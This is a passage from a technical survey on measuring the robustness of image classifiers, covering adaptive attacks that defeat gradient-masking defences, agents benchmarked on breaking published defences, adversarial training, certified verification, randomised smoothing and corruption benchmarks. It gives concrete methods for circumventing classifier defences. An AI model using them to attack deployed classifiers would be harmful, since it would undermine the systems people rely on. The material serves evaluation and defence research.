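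In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how common the problem was and how to get around it. For a step like rounding, the attacker runs the real classifier forwards but computes the gradient as if rounding had left the values unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but still useful. If a defence relies on randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, so the search follows the classifier's average behaviour. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* uses 20 draws. By Talluri's count, methods like these defeated seven defences from a single conference.

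The lesson was that inventors should test their defences with attacks designed specifically for them, known as adaptive attacks. Many then did so, though often not well enough. *AutoDojo* (2026) recounts that in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences that had already gone through adaptive evaluation. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. This keeps happening because inventors have little incentive to break their own defences, since doing so means starting again instead of publishing a result.

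AutoAttack helps by leaving fewer choices to the inventor of a defence, but a fixed set of attacks cannot be tailored to every new design. *RobustBench* (2021), which introduced the public leaderboard, invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks so that defences do not simply become good at resisting AutoAttack.

One example is a network that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-100, a dataset with the same kind of tiny photographs as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. The network has an added component called MeanSparse, which replaces small deviations of the network's internal values from their average with the average itself, much like the rounding above. The network scored 44.78% under AutoAttack, but an attack that applied automatic PGD with a substitute gradient for MeanSparse brought this down to 42.25%. The same network without MeanSparse scores 42.67% under AutoAttack and 42.66% under the strongest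 attack known, so the whole apparent improvement came from how the network was tested.

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's data also uses MeanSparse, and its score of 75.28% comes from AutoAttack. This figure is probably somewhat too high as well. AutoAttack looks much more dependable for conventional adversarially trained networks. On the CIFAR-100 list, stronger attacks have lowered only three other scores, none by more than about a tenth of a point, although an unchanged score may just mean that nobody has tried very hard to lower it.

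Defences that clean the input or rely on randomness deserve more suspicion. Talluri describes 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues, who found that the robustness of purification with image generators collapses once the attacker computes the gradient correctly and draws enough random samples. He also cites work that found hidden gradients in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, under certain training settings, so even well-established methods need checking.

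### Handing the search to AI agents

Tailoring an attack takes expert time, which makes it a natural task for AI agents. Carlini and colleagues used 75 defences to test how well agents do it. Of these, 51 use code that researchers released with their papers or that others wrote to reproduce them. The other 24 come from a self-study course that presents known defences in tidy code. The agent gets the defence's code, a budget and 1,000 pictures to alter. It succeeds if it pushes the classifier's accuracy below half its value on clean pictures.

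The agent follows the stages a human expert would, first getting the code to classify a picture, then obtaining a usable gradient, then trying the one-step attack and finally extending it to PGD. The best agent on the research code, based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the first stage on 31 of the 51 defences, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the last on 11, so 29 of its 40 failures came before it had begun any attack. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow, mainly because they kept calling functions that this version lacks. When agents reached the last stage and failed, the cause was usually hidden gradients, which they did not work out how to repair.

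In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that a group of agents together broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of the research defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research defences. Coding agents have become far more capable since these 2025 models, so the figures are best read as a lower bound for current agents. A perfect score may be impossible, since some defences may be robust enough that no attack within the budget could halve their accuracy.

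For reliability assessment, this benchmark's success criterion matters more than the success rate. An agent that reduces a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 44% meets the criterion, even if a better attack would have reduced it to 5%. Agents can already usefully expose defences that do not work at all, and at early 2025 prices an attempt cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence. The benchmark does not measure the harder task of removing the last few percentage points of accuracy, as the attack on MeanSparse did.

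Talluri automates a different part of the work with a program that looks for signs of hidden gradients before running the computationally intensive attacks. He reports that 92% of its warnings on CIFAR-10 leaderboard entries were correct. An assessor would also want to know how many cases of hidden gradients the program misses.

### Adversarial training and its price

The same search can make a classifier more robust. In adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues put into its standard form in 2017, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise the worst-case loss:

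min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where δ is any alteration within the budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. In practice the software takes a small batch of training pictures, runs PGD on each, adjusts the weights so as to classify the altered pictures correctly, and moves on to the next batch. If PGD takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as long. To save time, developers of ImageNet classifiers often use fewer, and the four that Reznik and colleagues tested had trained with three.

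Reducing the computation for the search too far can make training ineffective, because the network learns to withstand only the search used in training. If that search takes a single step, the network may learn to make the step fail without removing the errors it was meant to find, which is called catastrophic overfitting. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one-step training with added noise is nearly as good as PGD training on CIFAR-100 at the usual budget, with 22.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack against 23.8%. At a budget of 32/255, one-step training reaches 0.00%, against 4.1% for PGD training.

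Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, but research papers rarely include the score of a comparable ordinary network, which is needed to measure the drop. For nearly all of the 186 robust classifiers on four RobustBench leaderboards, Bunzel found the clean accuracy of an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The last two columns give the average difference in percentage points, first for all matches and then for identical designs only.

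| Pictures and budget | Robust classifiers | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

About half of the matches are approximate, and only ten are exact on CIFAR-100, so the 17.5-point figure there is less certain than the rest. The comparison also does not fully isolate the effect of adversarial training. Many of the robust networks learned from millions of additional synthetic pictures, which probably makes the loss look smaller than it is. The ImageNet baselines probably also make it look smaller, because they use the standard model library's original training recipe, although better ones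 exist. The overall picture is still clear enough, since only two robust classifiers beat their matched baselines, each by about 0.4 points.

Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Take the first row, where the matched ordinary network would score about 95.1% on clean pictures, and assume that it gets every attacked picture wrong. If a share q of all pictures comes from an attacker who stays within the budget, the robust network makes fewer errors overall when

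53.4 · q > 7.6 · (1 − q),

which means when q is above about 12%. For the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier, whose clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary one, the threshold is about 7%. Few classifiers face attacks that often. The sum treats all errors as equally costly, though, and an attacker will choose the ones that do the most damage. A bank might happily accept many extra false alarms to stop a single fraud.

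### When the threat model decides the answer

All these figures are for one kind of alteration of one size. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation*, the AutoAttack score of PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks falls from 47.0% at a budget of 8/255 to 33.3% at 12/255 and 11.5% at 32/255. The last score is barely above the 10% that a classifier would get by giving every picture the same answer. Changing the kind of alteration can lower robust accuracy just as much. Talluri cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 classifiers against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst type for each classifier, robust accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

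For photographs, there is no principled reason to choose a budget of 8/255 over 12/255. Budgets for data from scientific instruments have a better basis, because physicists measure the instruments' noise. Two studies from 2026 use such measurements to set budgets for classifiers that face no attacker. In these studies, the search represents the least favourable noise.

Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, examined a small network at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber. This works only at a precise angle, so operators rotate each crystal while two monitors, one near the crystal and one at the absorber, record the particles lost. The network classifies successive stretches of the two signals, called windows,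 by whether the crystal is deflecting particles properly, partially or not at all. Its accuracy on 296 test windows is 93.9%.

The two signals vary for different reasons. Each monitor has its own electronic noise, while fluctuations in the beam affect both monitors at once. The threat model therefore has two parts. If σ_c is the spread of monitor c's signal, the permitted change at time t is

δ(t, c) = σ_c · [ 0.10 · u(t) + 0.02 · v(t, c) ],

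where the attacker chooses u and v between −1 and 1. The beam part u(t) is the same for both monitors, and v(t, c) can differ. Fink and colleagues took the 0.10 and 0.02 from noise in ordinary recordings, as a cautious upper limit.

Before a window reaches the network, software rescales each signal to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then adds zeros at the front to bring it to a fixed length. An off-the-shelf attack alters the network's input directly, after these steps. It can therefore produce inputs that no reading from the monitors could, by changing the added zeros or shifting a signal's average away from 0.

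The measured robust accuracy was 9.5% with the off-the-shelf attack and a single limit of 0.12 on every value, and 79.4% with the realistic threat model and the software included in the search. Most of the difference came from leaving out the software. An attack that kept to the rescaling and the zeros, but let the two signals vary independently up to the full limit, gave 66.9%. When Fink and colleagues ran the off-the-shelf attack's alterations through the real software, most of them no longer worked, and the measured robust accuracy rose to 76.7%.

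A search therefore gives an upper bound only if every alteration it tries could actually occur. The 9.5% is not an upper bound on anything relevant to the collider, and an assessor who relied on it might have rejected a fairly robust classifier. The 79.4% is an upper bound, though a stronger search could lower it. A second attack library, given the same task, reported 83.8%, so the lower figure is the better estimate. The 79.4% does not mean that noise will disrupt the classification of one window in five, because noise is not chosen to produce the worst case.

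Fink and colleagues used adversarial training, continuing the network's training on attacked windows. This raised robust accuracy from 79.4% to 86.2%, and from 39.2% to 57.8% when they doubled the budget. Clean accuracy did not fall, going from 93.9% to 94.3%, a difference of about one window. The dataset had fewer than 1,700 labelled windows in total, so the attacked copies may have helped simply as extra training data.

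*Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (Flek, Jungs et al., 2026) applies attack searches to three networks that classify simulated particle collisions. One uses 12 measurements, such as momenta and angles, to separate collisions that produce top-quark pairs from those that produce W-boson pairs. The budget for each measurement is three times its uncertainty, which the paper sets at 2% of the value for momenta and 0.1% for angles.

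They also required the altered data to look right as a whole. Physicists check simulated data by comparing the distribution of each measurement with the real one, so an alteration that shifted every momentum upwards would be easy to spot. The search therefore subtracts a penalty from the loss when the distributions change or the shifts grow large compared with the uncertainty. To test this, they trained another network to tell altered top-quark collisions from unaltered ones, and it did no better than guessing.

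Under these constraints, the search changed the networks' decisions on only 2–3% of collisions, mostly ones already close to the decision boundary. At a fixed rate of false alarms, the share of top-quark collisions that the first network found fell from 60.0% to 58.0%. A simple rule based on the number and momentum of particle jets was unaffected but found only 39.4%, so the network was much more useful even under attack, though less robust. Because of the penalties, the search did not look for the worst case within the uncertainties alone, which could be considerably worse.

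When Flek and colleagues retrained the networks on a mixture of original and altered collisions, the difference between the two kinds of data nearly disappeared. However, they appear to have tested the retrained networks on alterations made to fool the original ones. Defences against image attacks have often passed such tests and then failed against a new search, so the retrained networks may be less robust than they look.

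## Proofs and random sampling around an input

When an attack search fails, a better one might still succeed. Nobody can try every permitted picture. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 values, which allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures. A certificate covers all of them at once, because it is a proof about the whole region around the original. Let R_C be the share of test pictures that a classifier gets right and for which the assessor has a certificate. With R as the true robust accuracy and R_A as the share that survives an attack,

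R_C ≤ R ≤ R_A.

### Bounding a network's output

Interval propagation is the simplest way to get a certificate. The software passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. It adds two ranges by adding their lower ends and adding their upper ends, and it applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, to each end. If the lower end of the true class's score range is above the upper end of every other class's range, no permitted alteration can change the decision. The calculation takes about twice as long as classifying the picture.

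However, the ranges can be much too wide. Take a tiny network that receives one number x, outputs ReLU(x) − x, and answers "dog" if the output is above −0.1. For x between 0.4 and 0.6, ReLU(x) equals x, so the output is always 0 and the answer is always "dog". Interval propagation puts ReLU(x) between 0.4 and 0.6 and −x between −0.6 and −0.4, which gives an output between −0.2 and 0.2. It treats the two terms as unrelated and so includes 0.4 − 0.6, which no single x can produce. The range contains the true value, but it extends below −0.1, so it can't certify the answer. In a deep network this looseness can grow from layer to layer.

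Better methods keep track of how each unit depends on the input by bounding it between two straight lines. For x between 0.4 and 0.6, both lines are x itself, so the bounds show that the output is exactly 0. A unit is harder to bound when its input can be negative or positive. For x between −0.2 and 0.6, the line 0.75x + 0.15 lies above ReLU(x), and any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies below it. Setting α = 0 gives a lower bound of −0.6 on the output, while α = 1 gives the true minimum, 0. The verification program α,β-CROWN therefore searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

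If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. In the tiny network, the output is −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, and each case is easy to solve exactly. The verifier bounds each branch and splits it again if the result is unclear, until it has proved every branch safe or found a real adversarial example. With 30 unsettled units there could be a billion branches, so the method depends on settling most of them early.

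*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which decide every case given enough time, from conservative ones, which may fail to certify a safe picture. It reported that no exact method had yet worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units.

### What verifiers can prove

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 verification programs on the same problems with fixed time limits in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problems.

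| Problem | Weights in the network | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet pictures | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet pictures | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
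| Traffic signs, weights of +1 or −1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

These shares are not certified accuracies, because the people who set the problems chose the cases. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, they left out pictures that a simple method could already certify. The ImageNet result is impressive for the size of the network, but it covers only 18 cases, some of which let the attacker change just one pixel. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Transformers use more complicated operations than ReLU networks, and 77 of the competition's transformer cases remained unproved even though the networks were tiny and the budget was only 1/255.

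For the sentence filters, the problem's designers reworded each sentence in several ways, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier had to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same class. Many points in the box may correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be impossible in practice. A proof for the whole box still covers the real sentences inside it.

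A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than the winner. This perfect score is weak evidence of its reliability, because the designers had removed most pictures with known adversarial examples from that set, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

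Rounding is another reason a proof may not hold for the running classifier. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but processors round, and Ladner and colleagues note that results very close to a decision boundary can change with the details of the calculation. At least one program, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. If a program doesn't, its proof strictly applies only to an idealised network that computes without rounding.

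### Certified accuracy compared with attacks

Deterministic proofs still scale poorly, so developers who want high certified accuracy usually train smaller networks to have tight bounds. Ladner and colleagues give results for six such networks, using the verifier α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For a CIFAR-10 network trained for a perturbation budget of 8/255, clean accuracy was 57.2% and certified accuracy was 35.5%. The verifier ran out of time on another 1.3% of images, so the network's true robust accuracy on the test set is between 35.5% and 36.8%.

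The classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard average 53.4% at the same budget, and the best scores 75.28%. Those figures come from attacks, so they are upper bounds, but looseness in the proof lowers the certified figure by at most 1.3 points, which is too little to explain why it is so low. The network is less robust than the leaderboard scores suggest the others are, so developers accept a weaker classifier in exchange for provability.

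The proofs are less conclusive at smaller budgets. A wider network trained for 2/255 had 85.4% clean accuracy and 60.3% certified accuracy, with 14.3% of the pictures undecided, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%. Processing the undecided pictures alone for all six networks, one after another on one machine, would take nearly 35 days.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues add random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in many copies of a picture, run the network on each copy, and take a vote. This voting procedure is itself a classifier. Its vote shares change only slowly as the picture's colour values change, whatever the network's internal structure, so the method does not require analysing that structure.

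Suppose that the network answers "dog" on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. An attacker who shifts the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. To win the vote, the attacker has to bring the share of "dog" answers down to one half. The arrangement that helps the attacker most puts all the wrong answers beyond a flat boundary, directly in the path of the shift. Along any one direction the noise follows a bell curve, so this boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the picture, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. After the shift, the share of "dog" answers is

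Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of the shift. This stays above one half as long as

‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Cohen and colleagues prove that no other arrangement of the wrong answers is worse, so the result holds for every network. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.64. With p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. They also prove that certifying a larger radius requires more information than the vote shares.

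Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how far an ordinary network's nearest error lies from a picture. The formula gives a guarantee only if the classifier in use takes the vote.

The guarantee is also much better suited to L2 budgets than to L∞ budgets. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount moves the image an L2 distance of √3,072 (about 55) times that amount. An L2 radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees robustness only up to an L∞ budget of about 2.9/255. The usual budget of 8/255 would need a radius of about 1.74.

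#### The price in samples and accuracy

Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the assessor estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. *RRISE* (2026) describes the standard procedure as using 500 to 10,000 noisy copies per picture. If the lower limit is above one half, the picture gets a certificate. If 90% of the copies give the right answer and the assessor accepts a 0.1% risk of a false certificate, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is about 0.52 for 500 copies and 0.61 for 10,000.

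Certifying a large radius takes many more copies. Even if every copy gives the same answer, 1,000 copies can certify a radius of at most about 1.23, and 10,000 copies a radius of at most about 1.60. The 0.1% risk also applies to each picture separately, so up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be expected to be false.

The noise itself lowers accuracy, and more noise is needed to certify larger radii. Cohen and colleagues report these results for ImageNet, choosing the best σ for each radius:

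| L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

An L2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change 100 pixels by 25 colour steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, found that the best amount of noise varies greatly from picture to picture, so they choose σ separately for each one. An attacker might then change the picture just enough to change σ, so the method also puts the choice of σ to a vote and certifies it in the same way. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the risks of error add up. Voting twice adds about 60% to the computation for each decision. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1.0 was 16–20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that adapt the noise.

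Some recent certified accuracies look much higher because they use a different distance. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 77.0% on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3.0, on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all the colour values. Within a radius of 3.0, an attacker could change three colour values over their full range, or all 3,072 by a quarter of a colour step each.

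### Rotation, brightness and weather

Distance budgets describe changes in weather or viewpoint poorly. Brighter light can shift every colour value by 30 steps, far outside the usual budgets, yet a single number can describe the change. Adding a first layer that computes the altered image from that number lets a verifier check a range of brightness levels instead of a region with 3,072 dimensions.

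Rotation and camera movement are harder, because each colour value changes in a complicated way as the view moves. One problem in the competition uses indoor scenes. Each pixel's limits are the lowest and highest values it reaches during a small camera movement, and a tool must produce a proof that covers every picture within those limits. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees to either side, so an assessor would need about 2,000 such proofs to cover one degree of rotation for one picture.

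Rain and fog have no simple formula, so researchers train a second network to produce the altered pictures. The verifier treats this generator and the classifier as one network and checks a range of the generator's settings. The competition included such a problem, with handwritten digits and a slanting distortion. Several programs settled all 72 cases, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to the other eight. The networks in this problem contain smooth S-shaped units as well as ReLUs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes a method that encloses the S-shaped curves between straight pieces and refines the pieces where necessary.

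A certificate of this kind covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator's fog does not look like real fog, the proof is still correct but provides little evidence about driving in fog. Checking whether the generator is realistic requires real pictures.

### Measuring the share of alterations that fail

The usual name for the average-case measure, the share of random alterations that leave the decision correct, is probabilistic robustness. Zhao and colleagues estimate the failing share λ in a small region by plain Monte Carlo sampling, before combining many regions into an overall failure probability. They draw n random alterations, count the failures, and divide by n. The standard error is

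√( λ(1 − λ) / n ).

For example, 20 failures in 1,000 draws give an estimate of 2%, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The method works badly for rare failures. If n draws produce no failures, the assessor can say with 95% confidence only that λ is below about 3/n. Showing that fewer than one alteration in a million causes a failure would take about three million draws for a single picture.

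Multilevel splitting reduces this number by approaching the failures in stages. Webb and colleagues (2019) applied it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. The software first draws random alterations and ranks them by how close the classifier comes to an error. It keeps the worst tenth, copies them, and moves the copies about at random without letting them become less dangerous than the weakest one it kept. Then it again keeps the worst tenth. If it reaches actual errors after six such stages, the estimate is

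0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001.

With 1,000 alterations per stage, the typical error of this estimate is about 23% under ideal conditions. If refreshing each alteration takes 50 random moves, the estimate requires about 300,000 runs of the network. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs for the same precision.

The random moves have to explore each stage thoroughly. If the failures lie in a small pocket with no gradual slope leading to it, the software may miss them and greatly underestimate the failure probability. Cohen and colleagues decided against using the method for their certificates because it appeared to lack formal guarantees against such errors.

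Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, instead extrapolate the probability of failure from a sample. They randomly alter the input and record the highest confidence that the classifier gives to any wrong class for each alteration. If these values do not follow a bell curve, Levy and Katz transform them so that they do. They then use the curve to estimate the probability that a value exceeds a threshold at which the classifier would err. For example, if the values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.08, a threshold of 0.5 is five standard deviations above the mean, and the estimated failure probability is about three in ten million.

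This takes far fewer draws, but the estimate depends on the shape of the curve where there are no data. A sample of 1,000 can show that the middle of the distribution looks like a bell curve, but it cannot test the fit five standard deviations from the mean. If the tails are heavier than the bell curve's, the true probability could be thousands of times higher than the estimate. The method seems more useful for comparing classes or networks than for supporting a claim about very rare failures. Levy and Katz found that some classes in the same network were much more robust than others.

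*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods by probabilistic robustness across 229 networks. The table shows three versions of one CIFAR-10 network. The noise changes each colour value by up to 0.03 (close to 8/255) or up to 0.12.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Still right under noise of 0.03 | Still right under noise of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
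| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training provides probabilistic robustness "for free", so there may be little practical need for special methods. But the last two columns count only pictures that the network got right before the noise, and reliability also depends on the original errors. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives the share of all pictures that each network gets right under noise. Under the weaker noise, this is about 92.6% for the ordinary network, 93.3% for the one trained with noise, and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one, which is the worst of the three. Under the stronger noise, the adversarially trained network is the best, with 79.5% against 44.6% for the ordinary network and 66.4% for the one trained with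 noise.

The error rate also varied between pictures, which the averages don't show. For about 10% of the pictures that the ordinary network originally classified correctly, more than 1% of the alterations at the 0.03 level caused an error. After adversarial training, the share of such pictures was about 2%.

### Whether a small failure probability is enough

Zhang and colleagues accept a small probability of failure in many applications because they consider it more realistic to manage some risk than to eliminate it. Developers who demand zero failures may also give up a lot of clean accuracy to remove errors that might never occur in use.

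A low failure probability is almost no evidence of security against an attacker, who can search for failures instead of drawing alterations at random. If a classifier fails on one alteration in a billion, 1,000 random draws have at most a one-in-a-million chance of finding a failure, but a gradient search may find one in a few dozen steps. In the *PRBench* results, the network trained with noise stayed correct on 99.1% of random alterations, but AutoAttack still made it misclassify every picture.

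Even without an attacker, the score depends on the kind of noise. At the 0.12 noise level, the ordinary network scored 47.1% with uniform noise but 30.6% with Gaussian noise. Zhang and colleagues tested only noise that changes each colour value independently, whereas a shadow or a dirty lens changes neighbouring pixels together.

Randomised smoothing partly resolves the dispute, because it turns an average into a worst-case guarantee. If a network fails on 10% of noisy copies of an input, and the noise has a standard deviation (σ) of 0.5, no attacker can overturn the majority vote by changing the input within an L2 distance of 0.64. The attacker may know many noisy pictures on which the network fails, but cannot choose which noise the classifier will draw. The classifier has to run the network many times for each decision, typically about 100 times for an answer and thousands for a certificate.

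## Benchmarks of changed conditions: simulated corruption and newly collected data

There are two ways to test how well a classifier performs in rain, with a blurred lens or in another country. Assessors can alter an existing test set with software that imitates effects such as fog or blur, or they can collect and label new pictures or rephotograph old ones under controlled conditions, which costs more. Software can produce millions of examples with known labels, but only for changes that its developers anticipated and programmed.

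### Simulated corruption

The best-known simulated test set is ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it by applying 15 corruptions to each image in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use as a test set. The corruptions are three kinds of pixel noise, four kinds of blur, four effects of weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital changes, such as JPEG compression and altered contrast. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the test set. The software varies the effect between images where possible, for example by generating a different fog pattern for each one.

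Some corruptions are much harder than others. To put them on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet. If E(s, c) is the classifier's error rate under corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c),

where both sums run over the five severities. If a classifier gets 60% of foggy pictures wrong on average and AlexNet gets 80% wrong, the classifier's corruption error for fog is 75%. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 ratios. It is easy to misread. ResNet-50, for years a standard image network, had an mCE of 76.7%, which means that it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it got 76.7% of the pictures wrong.

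A network can also get a good mCE simply by being more accurate on all pictures. The relative mCE therefore subtracts each network's clean error before dividing, so that it compares how much accuracy the two networks lose. These are some of the scores from 2019:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
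| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but the corruptions lowered its accuracy slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two. The other networks in the table, however, lost less accuracy than AlexNet.

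The ImageNet-C scores are now mainly of historical interest. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, report that recent networks average close to or above 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, with little decline as the corruptions become more severe, and that the best networks have reached a plateau.

The mCE also does not measure the failure rate for any particular use, because it gives snow and impulse noise the same weight, even for a warehouse camera that will never record snow. Calculating a failure rate would require weighting the error rate for each corruption by the operational profile.

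Hendrycks and Dietterich made a companion set, ImageNet-P, in which each picture changes slightly from frame to frame. When the picture gradually changed size, the network ResNet-18 changed its answer between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time. Measuring this instability requires no labels, so it might be used to warn of errors. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this use by making six mild changes to each picture and recording how the answer and its confidence changed. On clean pictures, the resulting score identified errors less accurately than the classifier's stated confidence in every family of networks they tried, and for one family it took 8 to 15 times the computation. The score helped under simulated noise, where the stated confidence is misleading, but the benefit did not extend to unfamiliar kinds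 of shift.

### Training for the test

Developers often make a network more robust by augmentation, which means altering the training pictures at random. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training on the benchmark's 15 corruptions, since it should measure how a classifier performs on corruptions that are new to it. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that leaving out the exact corruptions is not enough to ensure this. For instance, networks trained on overlaid copies of slightly shifted pictures did much better on motion blur, even though it was not used in training, because the overlaid copies look blurred.

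They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For each combination, they used the internal values of a separate network to measure how closely the altered pictures resembled each corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, closer resemblance correlated with lower error (rank correlation above 0.6).

If that explains the good scores, the scores should fall on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues programmed 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that an ordinary network would make about as many errors on the new set as on the old one. They call this set ImageNet-C-bar. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 with several kinds of augmentation, and the last two columns show the improvement over ordinary training in percentage points.

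| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good. On the new set, Patch Gaussian, which adds squares of noise to the training pictures, loses nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix, which combines many different alterations, keeps more than half. Five networks whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as more training data, show no consistent loss, which supports the explanation.

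The new set has the same weakness as the old one, since its results depend on which corruptions it includes. Removing two of its ten corruptions would give AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating corruptions as data and holding some kinds back until the final test. By that standard, ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are a tiny sample.

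### New pictures collected by the old recipe

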